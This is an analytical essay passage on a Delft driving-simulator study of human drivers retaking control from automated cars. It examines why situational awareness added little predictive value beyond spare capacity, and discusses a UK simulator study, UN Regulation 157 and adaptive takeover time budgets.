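In the Delft experiment, awareness added almost nothing to predictions of takeover quality once the model included spare capacity. Awareness might really matter little at that stage, or the estimated effect of spare capacity might include some of the effect of awareness. The experiment might also have measured awareness badly or used situations in which it could make little difference. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

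### How overlap hides a predictor

If awareness and spare capacity carry much of the same information, whichever enters the model second will seem to add little. In a linear regression with two predictors, awareness adds this much to capacity:

added R² = (r_ya − r_yc × r_ac)² / (1 − r_ac²)

Here *y* is the outcome, *a* is awareness and *c* is capacity, so r_ya is the correlation between the outcome and awareness, and so on. The product r_yc × r_ac is the correlation awareness would have with the outcome only because it is correlated with capacity. Subtracting this product from r_ya leaves the part of the correlation that capacity does not account for.

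Suppose awareness has a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome, capacity has one of 0.40, and the two have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. By itself, awareness explains 0.30² = 9% of the variance. Added to capacity, it contributes much less:

(0.30 − 0.40 × 0.60)² / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.0036 / 0.64 = 0.6%

If awareness and capacity were unrelated, awareness would add the full 9%. With a correlation of 0.30 between them, it would add 3.6%.

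In the same example, capacity explains 16% by itself and adds 7.6% to what awareness explains. Together they explain 16.6%, including 8.4% that either could explain. Testing what awareness adds to capacity attributes all of that 8.4% to capacity, and the reverse test attributes it all to awareness. The arithmetic can't show which attribution is correct.

Liang and colleagues did not report the correlation between awareness and capacity (r_ac), but it can be estimated roughly from their prediction errors. The method is to treat each reduction in squared error, relative to the model with driver characteristics alone, as an R squared and solve the formula for r_ac. Where adding awareness made predictions worse, its contribution is set to zero.

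| Outcome | XGBoost | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Rating of risk | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Rating of satisfaction | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

(The formula can have two solutions, and these are the lower ones.)

For risk and satisfaction, all three programs imply a correlation of at least 0.60, which is enough to make a useful predictor appear to add almost nothing. For takeover time, the programs' estimates range from no overlap to a great deal, even though they come from the same 466 takeovers. The formula also assumes linear relationships and a single score for each measure, whereas these models used many inputs for each. These figures therefore cannot replace calculating the correlation directly.

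Anyone can now analyse the experiment's data, which Liang has put in a public repository, 4TU.ResearchData. The data include each driver's answers after every takeover, their eye movements and the simulator's recordings.

### Questions that ask nearly the same thing

Some of the overlap may come from how the questionnaire scores are calculated. Spare attention, from SART, is available attention minus demand, and spare capacity is capability minus demand. Subtracting demand from both makes the scores correlate even if nothing else connects them. If all three quantities were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would be 0.5, because demand would account for half the variance of each score. The Delft drivers rated the two kinds of demand in separate questions, which should lower the correlation. But a driver who found the traffic overwhelming would probably have given high ratings to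 both.

The capability rating also contains some awareness, because its statement about anticipating what would happen next is close to Endsley's definition of projection.

Even the driver characteristics in the models partly reflect situational awareness. The score for takeover skill combines 16 statements, including one about paying attention to nearby cars while the automation was on and another about realising that a takeover was necessary before the request came. The score for a reckless takeover style includes misjudging the speed of passing cars. Liang and colleagues treat these scores as traits, but the statements describe what drivers noticed during the experiment. The separate measure of awareness was therefore added to models that already contained some of the same information.

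If shared wording is the reason for the small contribution, awareness should add more without the duplicates. Researchers could test this by removing the anticipation statement from capability, spare attention from awareness, and the awareness-like statements from the characteristics, then rebuilding the models. This would not require a new experiment, because the public data include the answers to individual questions.

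### If awareness works through capacity

A driver who already knows that the left lane is empty has less to work out during the takeover and so has more capacity to spare. Awareness would then improve takeovers by freeing capacity, but it would add no explanatory value to a model that already included capacity.

Suppose awareness speeds up takeovers only by raising spare capacity, and each point of awareness raises it by half a point. On the line fitted to the Delft data, each point of capacity makes the takeover 0.33 seconds faster, so each point of awareness would make it about 0.17 seconds faster. But among drivers with equal spare capacity, the more aware ones would be no faster. Including capacity in the model is therefore sensible when the goal is the best prediction, but it would understate the total effect of awareness.

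The influence could also run from spare capacity to awareness, since a driver with attention to spare can check the mirrors more thoroughly. A third factor could also affect both. Azimi and colleagues describe Wickens's multiple resource theory, in which people have several partly separate supplies of attention, such as one for seeing and one for hearing. A non-driving task that uses up the supply needed for driving could lower both awareness and spare capacity.

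Liang does not choose between these possibilities. A diagram in the thesis has a box between the driver's circumstances and actions. The box contains both awareness and spare capacity, with no arrow between them. Liang also notes that researchers have not fully explored how such mental states affect each other.

The published errors allow a rough check of whether awareness affects the outcomes only through capacity. If it does, its correlation with an outcome should equal its correlation with capacity multiplied by capacity's correlation with that outcome. If we assume a correlation of 0.6 between awareness and capacity and use XGBoost's results for capacity, awareness by itself should have reduced the prediction error by about 4.8% for acceleration and 4.5% for braking. The actual reductions were 0.7% and 2.6% in XGBoost, and 3.0% and 6.7% in the random forest. In LightGBM, awareness increased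 the error for acceleration by 4.3% and reduced the error for braking by 1.0%. These results vary too much between models to show whether awareness works only through capacity.

An experiment could test whether awareness affects driving through spare capacity by changing what drivers know and measuring both their spare capacity and their driving. If it does, a display that reveals an overtaking car should also make drivers feel they have more spare capacity. Awareness can't be the only influence on takeovers, though, because counting backwards delayed Meteier's drivers without lowering their awareness.

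### Ratings given in hindsight

Drivers rated their capability after the takeover, and someone who has just passed the crash smoothly may remember having felt capable all along. The rating would then predict the outcome partly because the outcome had influenced it.

Drivers rated their awareness and their capability at the same point, so hindsight gives the capability ratings an advantage only if the capability questions are closer to the outcomes. They are closer, because Liang and colleagues designed the capability scale around the steps of this particular takeover, whereas the awareness ratings are more general.

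If capacity's advantage came from hindsight, capacity should most improve predictions of outcomes that drivers could easily feel. Its largest gains were indeed for satisfaction and perceived risk. But drivers can usually feel a near miss too, and capacity did not significantly improve predictions of the minimum time to collision. Hindsight also cannot explain why mirror checks had predictive power, because an eye tracker recorded them. Hindsight probably inflated capacity's advantage much more for the ratings of satisfaction and risk than for steering or acceleration.

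Researchers could test this by using the rating from one takeover to predict how the next one goes, since a driver's confidence after the fourth takeover can't be a result of how the fifth one went. The predictions would get somewhat worse anyway because the traffic and the memory task changed between takeovers, but if the ratings lost all predictive value, that would suggest hindsight. In a new experiment, researchers could pause the simulation just after the driver's first steering or pedal input and ask for the ratings then.

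### Measuring awareness too early

The eye measures for awareness came from the 30 seconds before the request, and those for capacity came from the takeover itself. At 100 km/h, a car covers 833 m in 30 seconds, so the crash was about a kilometre away when the awareness recording began. Drivers would have learned little at that point about the gap they needed later. Some requests came only about 30 seconds into the drive, so those recordings also covered drivers settling into the memory task. One awareness input counts looks at the takeover alert or button, although the alert had not yet appeared.

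This difference in timing could by itself produce the study's main finding. Measures taken before the request should best predict what drivers do immediately after it, and measures taken during the manoeuvre should best predict the manoeuvre. The results for awareness and capacity roughly fit this pattern. Liang and colleagues attribute it to a difference between reflexive and deliberate responses, but their data cannot distinguish that explanation from timing. A fairer comparison would take both sets of eye measures from the same period.

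Noisy measurement also reduces how much a predictor adds. Suppose true awareness correlates 0.50 with the outcome and 0.60 with capacity, and capacity correlates 0.40 with the outcome. A perfect measure of awareness would then explain 10.6% of the variance in the outcome beyond what capacity explains. If only 36% of the variance in awareness scores reflects real differences between takeovers, both of awareness's correlations are multiplied by 0.6 (the square root of 0.36), which lowers them to 0.30 and 0.36. The added contribution then falls to 2.8%. Noise in the capacity ratings would generally have the opposite effect and leave more variance for awareness to explain.

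SAGAT would have avoided some of these problems, because it could have tested what drivers knew after the request and its questions share no wording with the capability ratings. However, it might not have made awareness look any more useful. Schwindt and colleagues used it at about the right moment and found no correlation with takeover quality, though their study had only 32 drivers.

### Too few drivers for a small gain

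The 466 takeovers came from 57 people, so they contain less information than 466 takeovers by different people would. A standard formula gives the number of independent takeovers they are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC)

Here *n* is the number of takeovers and *m* is the average number per driver, which is 8.2. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between drivers. If that share is 20%, the 466 takeovers provide about as much information as 191 independent ones, and if it is 50%, about as much as 102.

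Some of the significance tests seem to assume more independent data points than 57 drivers can provide. The relation between gender and how much more time drivers wanted has a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁹. With 57 independent people, a p-value that small would require a correlation of about 0.99. The tests presumably counted each takeover, or each repeated run of the model, as independent evidence.

One paper that Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed contains the same kind of error. The researchers had tested ten people but analysed a correlation of 0.32 as if they had tested 54, which gave a p-value below 0.02. For ten people, the p-value would be about 0.37.

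This error usually makes results look too certain, so it can't explain why most of the gains from adding awareness were not significant. But it means the true size of those gains is less certain than the tests suggest.

A non-significant gain can also be real. Bakdash and colleagues give the example of a study of 24 people that finds a correlation of 0.33 (p = 0.11). The 95% confidence interval is −0.08 to 0.65, so the result is compatible with no relation and with a very strong one. In the Delft study, adding awareness to capacity cut XGBoost's squared error for takeover time by 4.9%. Researchers would need about 240 independent drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size from a single awareness score, after correcting for six comparisons.

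The models also had many inputs for so few cases. The largest had 51 inputs, with about nine takeovers and barely one driver per input. Liang and colleagues support their sample size by citing a study of takeover time that averaged 27 data points per input. Each irrelevant input gives a model another chance to learn a coincidence, so a single awareness score chosen in advance might have done better than the 17 separate awareness inputs. But the 20 capacity inputs still improved most of the predictions.

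If the models could identify individual drivers, this could also have reduced the added contribution of awareness measures. The models would have learned how each person usually takes over, including the effect of that person's usual level of awareness. A measure of awareness could then add only information about how awareness changed from one takeover to the next. But driver characteristics explained almost none of the variance in takeover time in the companion analysis, so identifying drivers can't have helped much to predict takeover time.

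### A task with little to find out

Drivers in the Delft experiment had little to work out, because they met the same kind of crash nine times and always had instructions to pass it on the left. After the first takeover or two, they would have known what the beeps meant, what was ahead and what to do. They therefore had much less to do of what Endsley calls comprehension and projection.

Drivers still had to find out whether the left lane was free, but even that hardly varied, since three of the nine scenarios had no other traffic. None of the ten outcomes clearly records whether a driver cut in front of another car. The researchers measured the minimum time to collision only up to the lane change, so it presumably concerns the crash ahead. A driver could have pulled out without knowing about an overtaking car and still scored well.

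A meta-analysis from other fields suggests that the task can matter a great deal. *Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems* combined 26 eye-tracking studies of simulation-based training in aviation, shipping, medicine, the military and industry. Gaze had an average correlation of about 0.48 with performance (23% of variance explained) when the simulation closely preserved the thinking that the real job requires, and about 0.18 (3%) when it did so only moderately. The studies presumably differed in other ways too, and driving was not among the fields. But a takeover with a familiar hazard and a prescribed response is probably closer to the second group, however realistic the simulator looks.

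If the task explains the small added contribution, situational awareness should add more to the explanation of takeovers in busy traffic than on an empty road. Researchers could check this in the public data, but Jia and colleagues' results for complex situations suggest the opposite.

Awareness should also add more when drivers face an unfamiliar hazard and choose their own response, but testing that would take a new experiment.

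### The case that awareness really adds little

The result is consistent within the Delft data. Seven measures of takeover quality and three programs give 21 tests of what awareness adds to capacity. Measured by average absolute error instead of RMSE, the predictions got worse with awareness in 15 tests and never improved by more than 2.0%. The tests all use the same takeovers, so they are far from independent, but a sizeable contribution would probably have shown up in some of them.

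With the same drivers and procedure, the awareness measures improved predictions of the button press even when the model included capacity. Noise and the small sample therefore can't be the whole explanation. The information in these measures was apparently not about how well people drove after taking over.

Once a driver has seen the crash and found a gap, knowing more about the traffic may not help them steer more smoothly. Driving skill, available time and the difficulty of the manoeuvre could matter more from then on.

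The finding is therefore probably right for this task and these measures. It is much weaker evidence about whether a driver's knowledge of the road matters, because the experiment never tested that knowledge and seldom required much of it. For risk and satisfaction, overlap and hindsight are the most likely reasons for the small contribution. For steering and acceleration, where mirror checks contributed the most, the timing of the eye measures is a more convincing explanation.

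### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could vary drivers' knowledge and their spare capacity independently. In half the takeovers, a display would mark a car that is about to overtake, and in the other half it would mark a car that doesn't affect the driver's choice. The non-driving task would be easy in half of each set and hard in the rest. The hazard would change each time, and drivers would have to decide for themselves whether to brake or change lanes.

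Shortly after each takeover request, the simulation would pause just long enough for two questions about the left lane and a rating of capability. The driver would then finish the takeover. The pause would give drivers extra time to think, so the researchers would also need some takeovers without a pause.

If awareness affects takeovers through capacity, marking the overtaking car should raise the capability ratings, and takeovers should improve only where the ratings rise. If awareness has an effect of its own, drivers should choose better gaps even when they feel no more capable. If awareness matters little, drivers should answer more questions correctly but drive no better. And if capacity was the better predictor in Delft because drivers rated it in hindsight, the capability ratings should predict much less when drivers give them before they know how the takeover ended.

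## What the findings mean for driver monitoring and takeover rules

Before a car returns control, it can easily check that someone is in the driving seat, but it is much harder to check what that person knows about the road or whether they could cope with it. Current rules mostly require the easy checks, and a British experiment shows how much those checks can miss.

### Films, puzzles and popcorn

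The UK Department for Transport commissioned *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, published in January 2025. Lacuna Agency, a research company, recruited 97 people for simulator trials at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, and each person did eight trials. The main results cover 63 people at UCL and 24 at Loughborough.

In the roadworks scenario, the car drove itself at 68 mph until a roadworks sign appeared, and the driver had to slow down for a 50 mph limit. In the congestion scenario, it drove itself at 37 mph until the traffic cleared, and the driver had to speed up. The automated driving lasted two to four minutes. In six of the trials, people watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, sipped water, or moved cotton balls from a packet to a cup to imitate eating popcorn. In the other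 two, they had no activity.

After the takeover request, drivers had up to 30 seconds to take control "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so". Nobody told them about the ten-second period in the rules for automated lane keeping. Average takeover times ranged from 3.1 seconds with no activity to 5.3 seconds after Tetris, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. Some drivers needed more than ten seconds, and a few took as long as 15 even when they had been doing nothing.

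Many phone users started driving without stopping what they were doing. At UCL, where touching the wheel or pedals was enough to take control, only 12% of Tetris players and 16% of film watchers fully stopped before driving. More than 90% of magazine readers fully stopped first at both sites. Some games kept playing music after the phone was on the passenger seat, and drivers looked back at the phone or tried again to turn it off while driving.

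The study concludes that phone users took over sooner because they did not stop, but its figures do not support this. Tetris players were slowest on average at both sites. Still, half of those at UCL took over within 3.7 seconds, so a rule based only on takeover time would pass many drivers whose game was still running.

At Loughborough, drivers had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, and 83% of Tetris players put the phone away first. The declaration may have prompted them to do so, although the simulators also differed and the group was small. The study recommends dropping this step from future experiments because it could delay takeovers. But Loughborough drivers were not significantly slower, and a real car might benefit from a similar step.

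Drivers at both sites rarely checked their mirrors. Between the takeover request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, they looked at the rear-view mirror for an average of 0.25 seconds and the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second. Five people never looked at a mirror in any trial. However, both scenarios required drivers to change speed but not lanes, so they had less reason to look.

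### Why the study set no threshold

One aim of the study was to find out how much awareness a driver needs for a safe takeover. Drivers rated their awareness with SART after every trial, but the average scores for the eight trials all fell between 34% and 38% and did not differ significantly. A trial with no activity had the lowest average, and the popcorn trial had the highest. Workload ratings did not differ significantly either. Yet when the drivers compared the activities at the end, they described phones and puzzles as the most immersive, and one said that after the phone and Tetris "you kind of forget where you are".

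The driving measures gave no clear threshold either. No activity had a significant effect on how often drivers strayed from their lane. In congestion, drivers took longer to reach an appropriate speed after using a phone. At the roadworks, UCL drivers took an average of 18.9 seconds to slow to 60 mph after no activity and 19.0 after Tetris, while Loughborough drivers took 2.6 and 3.6. The difference between the simulators was far larger than any difference between activities, so a threshold based on one site would not have worked at the other.

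The researchers ended by calling for better measures of awareness and clearer instructions for drivers. They did not use a direct test of drivers' knowledge, such as SAGAT, so they could not have said how much knowledge was enough.

### What the lane-keeping regulation requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems. These systems work only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original limit was 60 km/h, but since January 2023 the regulation has allowed up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to find a safe place to stop.

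The regulation requires several checks on the driver:

| Check | What the car must do | What the check concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Request a takeover if the driver is out of the seat for more than a second | Presence |
| Belt | Request a takeover if the driver unbuckles | Presence |
| Signs of activity | Warn the driver unless at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, have shown in the last 30 seconds that they are available | Being awake, which is a small part of capacity |
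| Hands | Make sure the driver has hold of the wheel when the system switches off | Physical readiness |
| Eyes or head | Confirm that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or facing the driving task, before a grip on the wheel alone can switch the system off | Attention, which awareness depends on |

A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head, so they can pass the activity check. A driver who falls asleep just after passing it could go unnoticed for 30 seconds. The car must then warn them immediately, and request a takeover if they don't respond within 15 seconds.

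The check on the eyes or head comes closest to measuring awareness, but it cannot show what the driver has taken in. It is also not required when the driver takes over by holding the wheel and pressing the off switch. None of the checks tests whether the driver knows about a car in the next lane, or compares what the driver can do with what the traffic demands.

The takeover request must include a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must become more insistent, with a vibration or similar warning if the car is moving. The car must also suspend any entertainment on its built-in screens. This requirement does not cover the driver's own phone, the item that the drivers at UCL most often failed to put aside.

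### Ten seconds is not a deadline

Under the regulation, the car may begin stopping by itself no earlier than ten seconds after the takeover request, unless it has a severe fault. The driver can still take over while it is stopping. The British study loosely describes this as giving drivers ten seconds to take control. A driver who needs 12 seconds has not broken a limit, but the car may already be slowing down by then.

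If the automation will have to end at a point known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 m in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this stop, takes another 96 m. The request must come at least 374 m before the point, which is 13.5 seconds away at 100 km/h, almost twice the time budget in the Delft experiment.

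For an unexpected event, the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, so the driver may get less warning. But the system must keep driving until the driver takes over, and it must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without help. A car that meets these requirements should not leave its driver seven seconds from a crash, as the simulated car in Delft did. The driver's first reaction time then becomes less important relative to how well they drive afterwards. The Delft awareness measures added almost nothing to predictions of that later driving.

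### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The UN's forum on vehicle rules amended the regulation in June 2025. The summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks such rules, mentions terminology and limits on lane changes but no new checks on drivers.

A year later, the forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The new UN regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

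According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on how manufacturers manage safety, on monitoring cars already in use, and on a "safety case" (an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe). Gaze apparently still counts, since a drafting note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) mentions a provision on gaze directed to "the driving task relevant area". A manufacturer might be able to include evidence about awareness or capacity in its safety case, but would first need a measure that works in a car.

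The forum also voted 35 to 0 for a regulation on systems that detect signs of fatigue and warn the driver, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). Fatigue makes drivers less capable, so such a system is a better indicator of a driver's capacity than a seat sensor, but fatigue is only one of the things that reduce capacity.

British law calls the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car the "user-in-charge", a term the Law Commissions proposed in 2022. This person does not have to watch the road and is not responsible for how the car drives itself. They must still be qualified and fit to drive, because they become the driver again after a takeover request. Parliament adopted the role in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which leaves much of the technical detail to later regulations.

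### Awareness for reactions, capacity for control

Liang and colleagues propose that cars monitor both awareness and spare capacity, because awareness helped to predict drivers' first reactions and capacity helped to predict how well they drove afterwards. For example, a car might give an earlier or stronger alert to a driver who had not looked up for several minutes, and more time or assistance to a driver with little spare capacity. This is reasonable to test, but the Delft results do not show that it would work. Awareness and capacity may have predicted different parts of the takeover partly because of when the researchers recorded drivers' eye movements, and a measure can predict poor takeovers without showing how to prevent them.

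Liang's thesis is about adaptive time budgets, which give drivers more or less time depending on their state and the situation. The line fitted to the Delft data gives a rough idea of what capacity could contribute. Predictions from spare capacity had a typical error of 1.22 seconds. If the errors follow a bell curve, a car that wants 95% of drivers to act in time has to add 1.645 × 1.22 = 2.0 seconds:

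| Spare capacity | Expected takeover time | Time needed for 95% of drivers to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.35 s | 4.4 s |
| −2 | 3.67 s | 5.7 s |

Both drivers would then need further time to complete the manoeuvre. The difference in capacity changes the time budget by 1.3 seconds, which is less than the 2.0-second margin needed to cover what the model cannot predict. If the car knew only the driver's age, experience and other characteristics, it would need a margin of 2.1 seconds. Measuring capacity would therefore help the car decide who needs more time, but would hardly reduce the margin.

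A car also cannot always give the driver more time, because a hazard may appear only when it is close. But the car can slow down, which Regulation 157 allows during a takeover request. A car covers 194 m in seven seconds at 100 km/h and in 8.7 seconds at 80 km/h. Slowing down also makes the task easier, so it should help drivers whether or not the car can measure their capacity.

### Capacity before the takeover

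Capacity is hard to monitor mainly because researchers usually measure it with questionnaires that drivers fill in afterwards. The Delft eye measures of capacity would also come too late for timing a handover, because they were taken during the takeover itself. Awareness is easier to monitor in this respect because a car can record the driver's glances at the road beforehand, although glances are weak evidence of what the driver has understood.

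The demand side of capacity is probably easier to estimate than the capability side. The car already measures its speed and has a rough count of nearby vehicles, and the Delft drivers had less spare capacity in heavier traffic. Müller and colleagues inferred spare capacity from how well drivers did a non-driving task, which might work for a game on the car's own screen but not for reading a magazine. Heart and skin sensors can detect stress, but a calm driver may still be inexperienced or have both hands full. A camera could at least check whether the driver is still holding a phone.

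When there is plenty of time before a takeover, the car could ask the driver to confirm aloud that they are ready, as was done at Loughborough. This would be inexpensive, but an overconfident driver would probably confirm too easily.

To find out whether any of these signals is good enough, researchers would have to record it before the takeover request and use it to predict how well people drive afterwards. They would have to test the predictions on drivers whose data was not used to build the model, and check that the signal makes them more accurate than a count of the surrounding traffic alone. Until a signal passes these tests, it would be safer for a car to use its estimate of a driver's capacity only to give extra time. If it gave less time to drivers who seemed capable, its mistakes would leave some of them with too little.
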